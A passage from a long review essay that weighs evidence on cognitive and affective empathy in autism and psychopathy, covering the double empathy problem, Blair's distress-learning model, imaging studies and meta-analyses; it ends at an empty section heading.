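The most specific doubts concern the eyes test. People may be able to pass it just by recognising expressions, so an autistic person's low score might reflect trouble reading faces, or trouble naming feelings because of alexithymia, rather than trouble with perspective-taking. Vocabulary also affects scores. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite one study in which how well people read hard-to-pronounce words aloud best predicted their scores. These doubts apply equally to the London study of psychopathic men, which used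 the same test.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau go further and argue that theory-of-mind scores fail to predict social behaviour. In one study they cite, of 395 autistic adults, the scores predicted neither autistic traits nor empathy. However, in *Judging meaning*, a 2020 study of autistic and non-autistic adults, a set of communication tests did predict the social difficulties that participants and researchers reported. Performance on the animated triangles was also associated with performance on tests of grammar and of drawing inferences from stories. This suggests that the tests measure something broader than reasoning about minds, and that the label "theory of mind" may be wrong.

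### The double empathy problem

In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that misunderstanding arises between two people, whereas all these tests locate it in one. He called this the double empathy problem. *Double Empathy* (Milton, Heasman and Sheppard, 2018) defines it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity" between differently disposed people. For example, an autistic colleague who says "that plan won't work" may be trying to save everyone time, while a non-autistic listener may hear contempt. Each has misjudged the other, but people usually attribute the failure to the colleague's autism.

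Despite its name, the double empathy problem mostly concerns cognitive empathy. It predicts that non-autistic people will have trouble reading autistic people, and that autistic people will understand one another better than they understand others. The first prediction has reasonable support. *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* cites studies in which non-autistic people recognised fewer autistic facial expressions, struggled to identify autistic people's mental states, and overestimated how much they had helped an autistic partner.

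The second claim is more doubtful. *Do you feel me?* describes a study in which autistic observers were just as poor at reading autistic expressions as non-autistic observers were. This suggests that those expressions were hard for anyone to read, at least in photographs.

The most influential support for the second claim came from a 2020 experiment in which 72 people passed a story along a chain. Details disappeared faster in chains that alternated autistic and non-autistic people than in chains made up of only one group. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 adults, 154 of them autistic, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. A journal accepted their plan before they recruited anyone, so they could not adjust their predictions to fit the results.

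The first person in each six-person chain watched a video of a man telling a short story, then retold it to the second person, who retold it to the third, and so on. Researchers counted how many of 30 details remained at each step. Every chain also passed on a factual passage. About two-thirds of participants knew whether the others in their chain were autistic.

The mixed chains did as well as the autistic and non-autistic chains. For the fictional story, the data were about eight times more likely if the type of chain made no difference than if it did, and for the factual passage they were 125 times more likely. Autistic chains did lose details of the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic chains, dropping about three more points out of 30 between the first person and the last. This difference may well be due to chance, since it was not predicted, its p-value was 0.042, and nothing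 similar was reported for the factual passage.

Participants also rated their rapport with each other on a scale from 0 to 500. Those retelling the passages gave ratings about 36 points higher in non-autistic chains than in mixed ones, which fits Milton's idea, but ratings in non-autistic chains were also about 33 points higher than in autistic ones. Crompton and colleagues write that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to each other, which is hard to reconcile with ratings in autistic chains almost as low as those in mixed chains.

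Autistic adults can pass information to one another about as accurately as other people do. This challenges the view that autistic people communicate poorly with everyone. However, the predicted breakdown between autistic and non-autistic people did not appear. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the greater variety among their participants may have hidden it, or that younger autistic adults may have been working harder to fit in. The original finding may also have been due to chance. Retelling a story depends on memory and clear speech, and a person can do it well with little idea of what the listener is thinking.

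### The critique and the reply

Livingston and colleagues had already criticized the theory's foundations in *The double empathy problem* (2024). A psychological theory should lead from a clear concept to a measure, and then to a testable prediction. They argue that double empathy lacks a clear concept because researchers use the term for several different things. In *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, they add that many researchers who claim to study double empathy never measure empathy. They also worry about clinical practice, because some clinicians and researchers already say that health professionals are generally unable to understand patients with social difficulties. Livingston and colleagues know of no reliable evidence for this claim.

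Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that this is a double standard. An earlier review by Bollen had found 31 conceptions of empathy in autism research, most of it unrelated to Milton's work. They add that standard measures are often based on non-autistic manners, for example by treating eye contact as a sign of interest. An autistic person who listens best while looking at the floor would score as uninterested.

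The charge of a double standard is fair, and it weakens the claim that autistic people lack empathy. But it doesn't support the rival theory, double empathy, since both could be badly founded. Bollen and van Grunsven also argue that poor understanding between autistic people need not count against double empathy, because autistic people grow up surrounded by non-autistic norms and get little practice with each other. *All the workplace is a stage*, a 2026 paper, makes a similar argument about the pressure of those norms at work. This explanation may be true, but if good understanding between autistic people supports the theory and poor understanding doesn't weaken it, no result could count against it. The theory's defenders would do better to predict in advance who should understand whom, for instance that autistic people who spend a lot of time together will read other autistic people more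 accurately.

Their last argument is ethical. People have used the idea of an empathy deficit to describe autistic people as less than fully human and to justify harmful treatments. That is a good reason not to call a low score on a story task "a lack of empathy", but it isn't evidence about how well autistic people read others.

### How much difference remains

On average, autistic people do worse than others on many tests of cognitive empathy. *Empathic Accuracy and Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Young Adults* (McKenzie, Russell and colleagues, 2021) describes the evidence for this as consistent, and describes three studies that suggest where the difference is greatest. Participants watched films of two people together and inferred what each was thinking and feeling, and the researchers compared their answers with what those people had reported. Autistic participants did as well as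 others when the pair were playing a board game, but worse when the pair were getting to know each other in an unplanned conversation, which has no rules to narrow down what someone might be thinking.

Results for any particular task are much less uniform. In *Specific Brain Activity During Theory of Mind Tasks in Autistic Individuals*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared error rates in 16 brain-imaging studies. Autistic participants made more errors in six, and the groups did not differ significantly in the other ten. Li and colleagues infer that autistic people may process the information differently rather than lack the core ability. But if there were no true difference, we would expect fewer than one of the 16 studies to find significantly more errors by chance. With around 18 autistic people in a typical study, a modest deficit would produce about ten null results.

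Autistic people's deficit on the Strange Stories is no larger than the one associated with psychopathic traits across theory-of-mind tasks. A deficit of 0.23 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.11 when the groups are equal in size, and the pooled correlation between psychopathic traits and poor theory of mind was 0.126. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a single task and the second from many.

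The comparison leaves out the autistic people most likely to struggle, because the stories require good language and most of the studies of adults described here excluded people with an intellectual disability or recruited only people who communicate in speech. The double dissociation requires a large difference in cognitive empathy, which is easier to find in young children and perhaps in unplanned conversation. However, the difference is hardest to separate from language ability in young children, and the evidence from conversation comes from three studies by one research group, with mostly male participants.

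## Emotional response to others' distress in psychopathy

People with psychopathy are only slightly worse than others at working out what someone thinks. Even the weaker version of the double dissociation therefore holds only if their emotional response to other people's distress is considerably more impaired than this ability. Blair's model explains how such an impairment could arise in childhood and why it would lead to harm.

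### How distress could teach a child not to hurt people

In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair asks how children learn that hurting others is bad, and argues that physical punishment teaches this poorly. People and animals come to dread whatever most reliably predicts something unpleasant. If a boy hits his sister and his father smacks him for it, the smack usually comes some time later, and only when the father is at home. The father is the best predictor of the smack, so the boy learns to be wary of him.

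His sister's crying follows the blow at once, whether or not an adult is in the house. From there the model has four steps.

1. The boy hits his sister, and she looks frightened or starts to cry.
2. He finds her face unpleasant to look at. He doesn't have to learn this, any more than he has to learn to dislike a loud noise.
3. After a few such episodes, the unpleasantness becomes attached to hitting itself.
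4. The next time he is about to hit her, the act already feels bad, and he is more likely to stop.

Watching another child cause the tears can have the same effect. If step 2 is weak, the boy never learns to associate hitting with the bad feeling. He may know that his sister is upset and that his parents forbid hitting, but hitting feels to him much like any other act. Blair also uses the model to explain why psychopathic offenders distinguish less than others do between acts that hurt someone and acts that only break a convention.

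The chain could also break at step 3. Blair lists three possible faults in the amygdala: it may receive too weak a signal, respond too weakly to a normal signal, or respond normally but fail to form the association. In the last case, the boy's emotional response would be normal and he would wince at his sister's tears, but he wouldn't learn from them. Blair expected the three to be hard to tell apart. Recording people's reactions to pictures can't distinguish the last fault from normal functioning, because it measures their response and not what they learn from it.

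The deficit may extend beyond responses to other people's distress. In some experiments that Blair cites, a researcher counts down the seconds to an electric shock. Most offenders sweat more as the shock approaches, but psychopathic offenders sweat less than the others and start later. If psychopathic offenders respond weakly to everything unpleasant, their weak response to a crying child is just one example, and calling it a "lack of empathy" is misleading.

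In most children, positive parenting that draws attention to the victim's feelings goes with less antisocial behaviour. Blair cites a 1997 study that found no such link in children with the emotional features of psychopathy. This fits the model, because a parent can draw a child's attention to a victim's distress but can't make the child find it unpleasant. However, the finding would also fit any account in which something other than parenting drives these children's behaviour.

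### Skin conductance

In *The Psychopathic Individual* (1997), Blair and three colleagues tested step 2 directly by showing pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners while recording changes in their sweating. The pictures were of people in distress, threatening things or neutral things. The psychopathic prisoners responded less than the others to the distress pictures, but the groups did not differ significantly in their responses to the threatening or neutral ones.

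The responses to the threatening pictures help to rule out simpler explanations. Prisoners who sweated little in general, or who found the whole session boring, should have responded less to the threatening pictures as well. The result therefore points to a problem with distress in particular. But 18 people per group are too few to show that the response to threat was normal, and the countdown experiments suggest that it may not be.

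Earlier researchers had measured reactions to signals associated with someone else's suffering. Blair cites two such studies, from 1976 and 1979, in which psychopathic participants reacted less than others, and one from 1970 that did not find this. A weak reaction in any of these studies could reflect less interest, less resonance or less personal distress.

### Watching pain and imagining it

Brain imaging should come closer to measuring resonance. If the brain regions that respond when your own hand hurts also respond when you see someone else's hand being hurt, you may be sharing some of that person's feeling.

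Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored 30 or more on the Psychopathy Checklist and 40 scored 20 or less. The men looked at pictures of bodily injuries and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. When the high scorers imagined being hurt themselves, the regions usually involved in pain responded typically, including the right amygdala and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex that is active when people feel pain or disgust. When they imagined another person being hurt, the activity was atypical. Men with higher scores on the interpersonal-affective factor had weaker responses in both regions.

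The high scorers could evidently follow the instructions and react to imagined pain of their own. Their reactions were weak when the pain was someone else's, which is hard to explain by a general insensitivity to unpleasant things.

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders and a comparison group of 26 people film clips of hands, including some in which one hand hurt another. Participants first just watched, then watched again after the researchers told them to feel with the people in the clips. Finally, the researchers did similar things to the participants' own hands to find out which brain regions responded to the real experience. While just watching, the psychopathic offenders activated those regions less than the comparison group did. The difference shrank markedly when participants tried to feel with the people in the clips.

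The two studies gave different instructions, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether an instruction helps. Decety and colleagues asked participants to imagine another person in pain, which a man can do purely as an exercise in perspective-taking, while Meffert's team asked participants to feel something. Both results would make sense if people with psychopathy can produce an emotional response on purpose but don't have one just from picturing someone else's pain. Nobody has given the same people both instructions, so the difference could also come from the samples or from the use of films in one study and photographs in the other.

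Other imaging results fit less well. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, 19 psychopathic offenders and 19 matched controls watched violent film clips, and the offenders had stronger responses in the insula and several other regions. The violence may have excited or interested them, but if insula activity can reflect excitement or interest, a weak insula response can't straightforwardly mean a lack of shared pain. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* reports weaker responses in movement and touch areas of the brain while offenders looked at faces or listened to laughter and crying. Responses were weaker for almost all the expressions, including happy ones, whereas Blair had thought that mimicry was probably intact and that the emotional problem did not extend to happiness.

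In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed imaging studies of this brain region, which many theories of psychopathy treat as important. Most of the results were null. A single imaging study of a few dozen prisoners therefore deserves little weight until other teams replicate it.

### Missing capacity or missing inclination

Someone who doesn't react to a stranger's pain may be unable to, or may not be inclined to. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, point out that most earlier experiments could not distinguish these possibilities, because participants only had to look. They scanned 67 people on probation or parole in New Mexico, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist. The pictures included snakes, burn victims and people crying. Before each picture, participants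 saw an instruction to watch naturally, or to increase or decrease whatever emotion it gave them.

While watching naturally, the high scorers had weaker responses than the other offenders in several brain regions, including parts of the frontal cortex and the left insula. When the high scorers tried to increase their emotion, the researchers found no region in which their response was weaker than the others'. Their brain activity then did not differ significantly from that of the other offenders watching naturally.

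Trying hard at anything can increase brain activity, so the rise might reflect effort instead of emotion. Shane and Groat compared attempts to increase emotion with attempts to decrease it, which should take similar effort. The left insula and amygdala were more active during attempts to increase emotion, which supports their view that the rise reflects emotion. However, when participants tried to decrease their emotion, they reported feeling less, but their insula was more active than when they watched naturally. Insula activity is therefore a poor measure of how much someone feels.

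The high scorers also reported emotions about as strong as everyone else's, even on the natural trials. Perhaps they felt as much as the others and the scanner measured something else, or perhaps they reported what they thought people ought to feel. With 15 high scorers, the study could easily have missed a real difference in the ratings. The amygdala, where Blair's model locates the fault, showed no group difference during natural watching.

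Arbuckle and Shane (2017) had earlier asked 22 parolees to increase their concern for people in pain, and brain activity rose even among those with high psychopathy scores. But some older evidence suggests an inability to respond emotionally. Blair cites a 1994 study that also gave participants an instruction, in this case to imagine frightening experiences, and only the non-psychopathic participants had a bodily reaction. Shane and Groat mention two studies that measured bodily responses while people tried to experience or suppress an emotion. One found no difference between high and low scorers, and the other found only vague relationships.

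The evidence that people with psychopathy can respond normally to others' distress when asked to therefore comes from three small imaging studies. There is stronger evidence that their spontaneous response is weak. The reverse was true of perspective-taking, where the ability was better established than the failure to use it.

Which explanation is right makes little difference to Blair's model. A child learns from a victim's tears only if he finds them unpleasant at the time, and usually nobody is there to tell him to feel something. When parents do say "look how upset she is", they are giving much the same instruction as Meffert's team did, and the family study suggests that this has little effect on these children.

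The distinction matters more for treatment and for blame. If offenders can produce the response deliberately, a therapist might be able to help them make it a habit. We would also be more inclined to blame a man who could have felt for his victim and didn't than one who could not. However, Shane and Groat showed each picture for six seconds, and a rise in brain activity over that time doesn't show that an offender could have felt for his victim during a robbery, or that the feeling would have stopped him.

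### What the pooled studies found

The 2022 meta-analysis by Campos and colleagues drew on 477 records and covered both affective and cognitive empathy. It analyzed people high in psychopathy separately from antisocial groups. These are the average differences from comparison groups, in standard deviations.

| | Affective empathy (g) | Cognitive empathy (g) |
|---|---|---|
| High-psychopathy samples | −0.40 | −0.22 |
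| Antisocial groups | −0.11 | −0.43 |

People high in psychopathy have a deficit in affective empathy nearly twice the size of their deficit in cognitive empathy. The double dissociation predicts a difference in this direction. But the effect size for affective empathy, −0.40, falls short of the conventional threshold for a medium effect. If scores are normally distributed, about a third of people high in psychopathy would score above the comparison group's average on affective empathy.

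The antisocial groups have the opposite profile, with the larger deficit in cognitive empathy. This is roughly the pattern a double dissociation requires, except that the second group is antisocial instead of autistic. A sample of prisoners chosen mainly for their criminal records could therefore show poor perspective-taking that has little to do with callousness.

*Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (Campos, Rocha and Barbosa, 2023) reports that, in the 2022 meta-analysis, only boldness, a mixture of fearlessness and social confidence, was associated with lower affective empathy but no difference in cognitive empathy. Meanness, the callous dimension, was associated with clear deficits in both, although one might expect the dissociation to be clearest in people with the callous traits that distinguish psychopathy from ordinary criminality.

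Campos and colleagues then surveyed 515 adults online and found much the same. Meanness was associated with less empathy of both kinds, while bolder people reported less affective empathy but better cognitive empathy. However, confident people may overrate their skill at reading others, and some researchers doubt that boldness is part of psychopathy.

Combining different emotional responses into one score can hide further differences. PsyPost's *Researchers map the specific empathy blind spots* describes a study in which callous people reported sharing little of what others feel and having little concern for them. Egocentric people also reported little concern, but their ability to share and understand feelings was relatively intact. If that is right, some people with psychopathic traits feel what others feel but care little about what happens to them.

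### The limits of self-report

In *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, Burghart and Mier (2022) accepted only one empathy questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, to avoid mixing measures. Their meta-analysis covered 72 articles and 15,016 people, although some articles dealt only with people's awareness of their own feelings. Higher psychopathy scores were associated with lower scores on three of the questionnaire's scales.

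| Scale | Pooled correlation with psychopathy | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | −0.29 | 8.4% |
| Perspective-taking | −0.22 | 4.8% |
| Personal distress | −0.14 | 2.0% |

The perspective-taking correlation is again stronger than the correlation on tasks with right and wrong answers (−0.126). The questionnaire may exaggerate the lack of concern in the same way, but there is no test of concern with right answers to compare it with.

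The personal distress scale comes closest to measuring what Blair's model describes, which is discomfort at the sight of someone suffering. If the model is right, this scale should have the strongest link with psychopathy, but it has the weakest. This is evidence against his model, though weaker than it first appears. Much of the scale is about how people cope in emergencies, and Campos and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether it measures what it should. The average may also combine the low-anxiety and high-anxiety variants of psychopathy.

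The questionnaires also overlap, because several of the psychopathy scales in these studies measure coldness or lack of empathy. A woman who agrees on one form that other people's problems leave her cold, and disagrees on another that she feels sorry for people in trouble, has answered nearly the same question twice. Respondents' answers to two such items will correlate whatever they actually feel. Some of the correlation of −0.29 must come from this overlap, but the total scores don't show how much.

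A preprint, *The Asymmetry of Psychopathy's Association with Negative and Positive Empathy*, illustrates a further problem, which is that questionnaire results may not match behavior. In four studies with 1,004 participants, questionnaires linked two forms of psychopathy more strongly to a lack of shared joy than to a lack of shared suffering, the reverse of what Blair's focus on fear and sadness would suggest. But when participants had the chance to empathize with virtual strangers, their psychopathic traits did not predict whether they preferred happy or unhappy ones.

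### A review with 89% null results

In *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* (2025), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Sonya McLaren and two colleagues reviewed 66 studies of people whom clinicians or researchers had assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* reports that the studies had 5,711 participants and contained 1,672 separate results. Only 182 were statistically significant, and the other 89% were null. Larsen and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that people with high checklist scores lack empathy.

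They counted results instead of averaging them because over a third of the studies had not fully reported the statistics needed for averaging, and more than a fifth of the test results were not reported at all. In a meta-analysis, around half the data would have been missing or estimated. This is a fair reason to distrust an average, but counting creates a different problem.

Counting null results does not distinguish those that fell just short of significance from those that showed no difference at all. The average study in the review had about 87 participants. By the power calculation used earlier for theory of mind, a two-tailed test with that many people would fail to detect a correlation of 0.126 about 79% of the time. So if all 1,672 results had tested for a real deficit of that size, about 79% would still have been null. The actual share was 89%, which is not far from this, so the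 count alone can't show that there is no deficit.

It does count as evidence against a larger deficit. The pooled difference in affective empathy, 0.40 standard deviations, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 when groups are equal in size. An average-sized study would detect a correlation of that size a little under half the time. If all the results had come from tests for such a deficit, roughly 55% would have been null.

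Larsen and colleagues also compared studies with high and low statistical power. In the high-powered studies, 89.3% of results were null, against 81.5% in the low-powered studies. If there were a real but small deficit, the high-powered studies should have found it more often. The pattern is what we would expect if some of the significant findings were false positives. A small study is easier to publish if it has an exciting result, and researchers who try several analyses can usually find one that reaches significance. Larsen and colleagues think this flexibility in analysis explains most of the significant findings.

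The comparison seriously weakens the argument that small samples hid the deficit, but doesn't rule it out. Most of these studies had far too few participants to reliably detect a correlation of 0.126, so "high-powered" must usually mean able to detect a larger one. Results from the same study are also not independent. Each study contributed 25 results on average, so a few large studies that tested many unlikely outcomes could produce an eight-point gap.

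The choice of tests matters even more. The review covered questionnaires and tests of emotion recognition, for both cognitive and affective empathy. Blair's model predicts trouble recognizing fear and sadness but not anger, happiness or surprise. A study that tested these five expressions separately and found exactly that pattern would add two significant results and three nulls to the count. Tests of perspective-taking, where the model predicts no deficit, would add more nulls. The count also did not include skin conductance or brain imaging, which provide most of the evidence for Blair's step 2.

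The review therefore weakens the broad claim that psychopathic offenders lack empathy more than Blair's narrower claim. In an essay on the book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) goes further, writing that empirical research has never corroborated any of the common claims about psychopaths. That is too strong for the claims about empathy. The pooled associations are modest and partly circular because the questionnaires overlap, but this overlap cannot explain the prisoners' weaker skin responses to distress.

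### When the diagnosis includes the finding

The Psychopathy Checklist includes an item for lack of empathy, so studies of high scorers partly find what they selected for. Dropping that item would change few people's totals by much, and it would not solve the problem, because the list also includes lack of remorse and shallow emotion. A rater who thinks a man is cold will probably score him high on all three.

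The evidence used to score the item can be circular. Blair writes that repeatedly inflicting serious harm can indicate a profound disturbance in empathy. If a rater scores a prisoner as lacking empathy because of what he did to his victims, that score can't then explain why he hurt them. People also hurt others out of fear, loyalty or greed, and may feel bad about it at the time.

This circularity should make a deficit easier to find, so the null results are harder to dismiss. Trained raters had already judged most of the people with high scores in the review to be unempathetic, yet these people usually did about as well on empathy tests as everyone else. Larsen and colleagues infer that clinicians cannot accurately tell who lacks empathy, and cite studies in which clinicians found remorse and empathy hard to score reliably.

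But the raters and the tests may be measuring different things. A rater is supposed to judge whether a man cares about the people he has hurt, and someone could correctly name the expression in every photograph without caring about anyone. A fairer check would be whether the checklist without its affective items still predicts a weak response to distress, measured without a questionnaire. Samples large enough for this exist. For example, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues gave the checklist to 804 imprisoned men, along with questionnaires on concern and perspective-taking.

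Courts use checklist scores in sentencing, and Larsen and colleagues warn that an assumed lack of empathy may be used to justify harsher decisions. Even if the pooled difference of 0.40 is accurate, many high scorers have above-average affective empathy, so a total score is a poor guide to what any one prisoner feels.

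## Emotional response to others' distress in autism

In 1999 Blair found that autistic children's skin conductance rose more when they saw pictures of distressed people than when they saw neutral pictures, as it did in typically developing children and in children with learning difficulties. He had already used a similar test with prisoners, and the psychopathic ones sweated less than the others when they saw pictures of people in distress. Together, the apparently normal response in autism and the weak one in psychopathy are the simplest evidence for the affective half of the double dissociation.

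Later work on bodily responses gives it only loose support. *Autonomic nervous system responses to social stimuli among autistic individuals* (2024) is a meta-analysis of involuntary responses, such as sweating, to social stimuli in general, not just to distress. Overall, the difference between autistic and non-autistic people was small and not significant. But results varied widely, and the groups did differ on measures of the parasympathetic system, which calms the body. As with the prisoners, sweating can't show whether a child shares another child's sadness, feels sorry for her or just wants the crying to stop.

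### One picture, two scores

In 2007 Rogers and colleagues gave the Interpersonal Reactivity Index to 21 adults with Asperger syndrome and 21 others. Song and colleagues' meta-analysis of empathy in autism lists the average scores.

| | Asperger syndrome | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 10.5 | 18.9 |
| Empathic concern | 16.9 | 20.0 |
| Personal distress | 15.8 | 9.6 |

The difference in concern was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval implied by these scores runs from almost no difference to a deficit of more than a standard deviation. The study therefore does not establish that people with Asperger syndrome care about others as much as anyone does. The only affective score that clearly differed was personal distress, which was higher in the Asperger group.

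A year later, Isabel Dziobek and colleagues introduced the Multifaceted Empathy Test, which measures both kinds of empathy with the same photograph. Participants might see a boy crying beside a flattened bicycle. They choose the word that best describes his feeling from a short list, and their cognitive score is the number of correct choices. They also rate their own emotional response to him and how aroused the picture makes them, and each set of ratings is averaged to give an emotional score. Someone who is bored or dislikes looking at faces should score lower on both parts, so neither reaction would easily explain a low cognitive score alongside a normal emotional one.

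The emotional ratings have no right answers, and they count even if the participant chose the wrong word. Someone who mistakes the boy's grief for rage and feels strong anger along with him would get a high emotional score.

In Dziobek's study, 17 adults with Asperger syndrome chose fewer correct words than 18 adults without it (11.9 against 13.1). Their ratings of concern were almost identical (6.3 against 6.2), though a study this small can't rule out a deficit of about 0.6 standard deviations. On a questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the same Asperger group scored lower for concern (16.0 against 19.7), a difference of borderline significance. The results may differ because the test shows participants an upset person, while on the questionnaire they report what they are usually like, which also depends on whether they notice that someone is upset.

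The best evidence for intact feeling on this test comes from *Multifaceted empathy differences in children and adults with autism* (Quinde-Zlibut, Williams and colleagues, 2021), a larger study that used a shorter version with 184 people aged 8 to 59, 83 of them autistic. The autistic participants' odds of choosing the right word were about 27% lower. If a non-autistic person got 70% right, a similar autistic person would get about 63%. The groups' ratings of shared feeling were practically equal. In a Bayesian analysis, which can support the absence of a meaningful difference instead of just failing to find one, the data favoured a negligible difference by about 17 to 1. However, the study excluded people with an IQ below 70.

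Autistic and non-autistic participants both reported sharing positive feelings more than negative ones, but the gap was smaller in the autistic group (0.46 standard deviations against 0.65). Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues describe the groups as about equal for negative emotions and say the non-autistic group gave higher ratings for positive ones. An earlier study they cite found the reverse in autistic adolescents, who showed a deficit only for negative emotions.

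### The imbalance hypothesis

In 2009 Adam Smith proposed the empathy imbalance hypothesis, which holds that autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy but have intact or even heightened affective empathy. Under this hypothesis, an autistic man who seems cold because he leaves the room when his sister starts to cry may actually be overwhelmed by her feelings.

According to *Reexamining empathy in autism*, people in the general population whose affective and cognitive empathy are out of balance tend to have more autistic traits. But someone can have such an imbalance without heightened feeling, if their cognitive empathy is far below average and their affective empathy is only slightly below average. To support Smith's stronger claim, researchers would have to show that autistic people's affective empathy is at least average.

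### What the pooled studies found

Fatima and Babu (2023) combined 35 studies and found that autistic people scored 1.26 standard deviations lower than others on cognitive empathy and 0.58 lower on affective empathy. The affective deficit was less than half the size of the cognitive one, but it was larger than the 0.40 deficit that Campos and colleagues found in people high in psychopathy.

Song and colleagues pooled 51 studies, with 2,095 people in the autistic groups and 2,869 in the comparison groups. Their results show that a single affective score can hide differences between the responses it combines. In the table, a minus sign means that autistic people scored lower.

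| | Questionnaires (g) | Tasks (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | −1.03 | −0.62 |
| Empathic concern | −0.51 | −0.43 |
| Shared feeling | +0.60 | −0.22 |

On questionnaires, the deficit in concern and the excess in "shared feeling" are nearly equal in size. A researcher who averaged them would get about +0.04 and might conclude that affective empathy is intact. Song and colleagues make this point, and such averaging probably explains some older findings of no difference. Fatima and Babu's figure is lower, which suggests that most of the measures they combined were closer to concern than to personal distress.

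The difference in shared feeling on tasks (−0.22) was not significant, and Song and colleagues describe this ability as intact. But the confidence interval runs from −0.55 to +0.10, so the deficit could be as large as the deficit in concern. Individual results ranged from about two standard deviations below the comparison group to more than two above.

Another weakness is that one of the largest "autistic" groups in the sample, with 274 people, seems to have qualified by scoring above 24 on a questionnaire of autistic traits, not by having a diagnosis.

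### Distress is not resonance

The +0.60 comes mostly from the personal distress scale, which has many questions about emergencies, so it gives less support to Smith's stronger claim than it seems to. People can be distressed without sharing another person's feelings. At a road accident, sirens and shouting might overwhelm an autistic bystander who has barely thought about the driver.

*Distinct Empathy Profiles in Autism and Social Anxiety* (Tikochinsky, Ben-Itzchak and Zukerman, 2025) compared 34 autistic students with 38 socially anxious students and 33 others. Both the autistic and the anxious students reported more personal distress than the others, so high distress is not specific to autism and may partly reflect anxiety. Only the autistic students reported less concern. Dividing distress by concern separated the autistic students from the anxious ones fairly well.

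The pooled results for concern are a serious problem for the double dissociation, which holds that people with psychopathy lack concern and autistic people do not. The autistic deficit of 0.51 converts to a correlation of about −0.25, close to Burghart and Mier's pooled correlation of −0.29 between psychopathy and concern. The autistic deficit may look larger than it is, because most of the studies compared diagnosed people with controls. Even so, questionnaires show lower concern in both conditions. Personal distress separates the conditions much better, with a correlation of about +0.29 with autism and −0.14 with psychopathy.

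A person may feel little concern because he is overwhelmed or because other people don't matter to him. A low concern score doesn't distinguish between these causes, so similar average scores in autism and psychopathy could have different explanations.

### Feeling the same emotion

To measure resonance, a questionnaire needs items about whether one person's emotion produces the same emotion in another. The Perth Empathy Scale has such items for five negative and five positive emotions. A typical affective item is "When I see or hear someone who is sad, it makes me feel sad." On the matching cognitive item, respondents report whether they can tell that someone is sad just by seeing or hearing them.

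*Empathy and Autism* (Brett, Preece and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from 239 people with a clinical diagnosis of autism and 690 without one. It found these differences after adjusting for age and gender.

| | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Recognising others' emotions | −1.08 |
| Sharing positive emotions | −1.03 |
| Sharing negative emotions | −0.51 |

These results contradict both versions of Smith's hypothesis, since the autistic group reported less of both kinds of shared feeling. They don't necessarily conflict with the high scores for personal distress. Someone who becomes panicky when a friend is sad will score high on distress, but can truthfully say that the friend's sadness does not make them sad.

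The deficit for positive emotions was twice the deficit for negative ones, so the response to distress is less affected than the response to joy. Questionnaires had shown a similar contrast for two forms of psychopathy. In autism, the contrast only partly fits the task results of Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues, who found little difference for negative emotions. Brett and colleagues cite that study as evidence of increased sharing of negative emotions in autism, a stronger claim than Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues make in their discussion.

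The deficit for negative emotions also depended on age. Older non-autistic people reported less sharing than younger ones, while autistic people's scores varied little with age. Beyond about 39, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Everyone answered only once, so this could be a difference between generations instead of an effect of ageing.

Answers to the affective items also depend partly on the ability to recognise emotions. A woman who doesn't notice that her colleague is sad can't become sad because of it. She may answer "rarely" to both the cognitive and the affective question, even though she would respond strongly if someone told her. Consistent with this, scores for recognising emotions and for sharing negative ones correlated at 0.35 in both groups.

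### Taking faces and voices away

Researchers can avoid this problem by telling participants what has happened to someone, so they don't have to read a face. Kimmig, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, gave 34 autistic adults and 33 non-autistic adults short written descriptions of emotional situations. Participants rated how a friend or a stranger would feel in each situation, how they themselves felt when imagining that person in it, and how they would feel if it happened to them.

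In Kimmig and colleagues' study, the autistic adults scored lower on cognitive and affective empathy, whether they imagined a friend or a stranger. The groups differed most when participants imagined the events happening to themselves. Once the researchers took this difference into account, autism no longer significantly predicted either kind of empathy. They suggest that altered emotional reactions in general, rather than a problem specific to other people, may explain the lower empathy. However, all three scores came from similar ratings of similar situations, so they would tend to rise and fall together anyway.

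The researchers scored each participant by comparing their ratings with the average ratings of 82 other people without autism. The score was a standardised regression coefficient, which, with a single predictor, equals the correlation r between the two sets of ratings. It shows how closely a participant's emotions followed the usual pattern across situations, but not how strong they were. For example, a man who hates surprises might imagine a friend's surprise party and feel dread on the friend's behalf. If most people feel delight, his dread lowers his score.

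The unstandardised coefficient also depends on the strength of the emotions. It equals r × (s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the spread of the participant's ratings and s₂ is the spread of the average ratings. The groups differed less on this measure. When Kimmig and colleagues also replaced the non-autistic averages with averages from the autistic group, the difference was no longer significant. The study therefore supports the claim that autistic people's emotions follow a different pattern more strongly than the claim that their emotions are weaker.

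### What questionnaires miss

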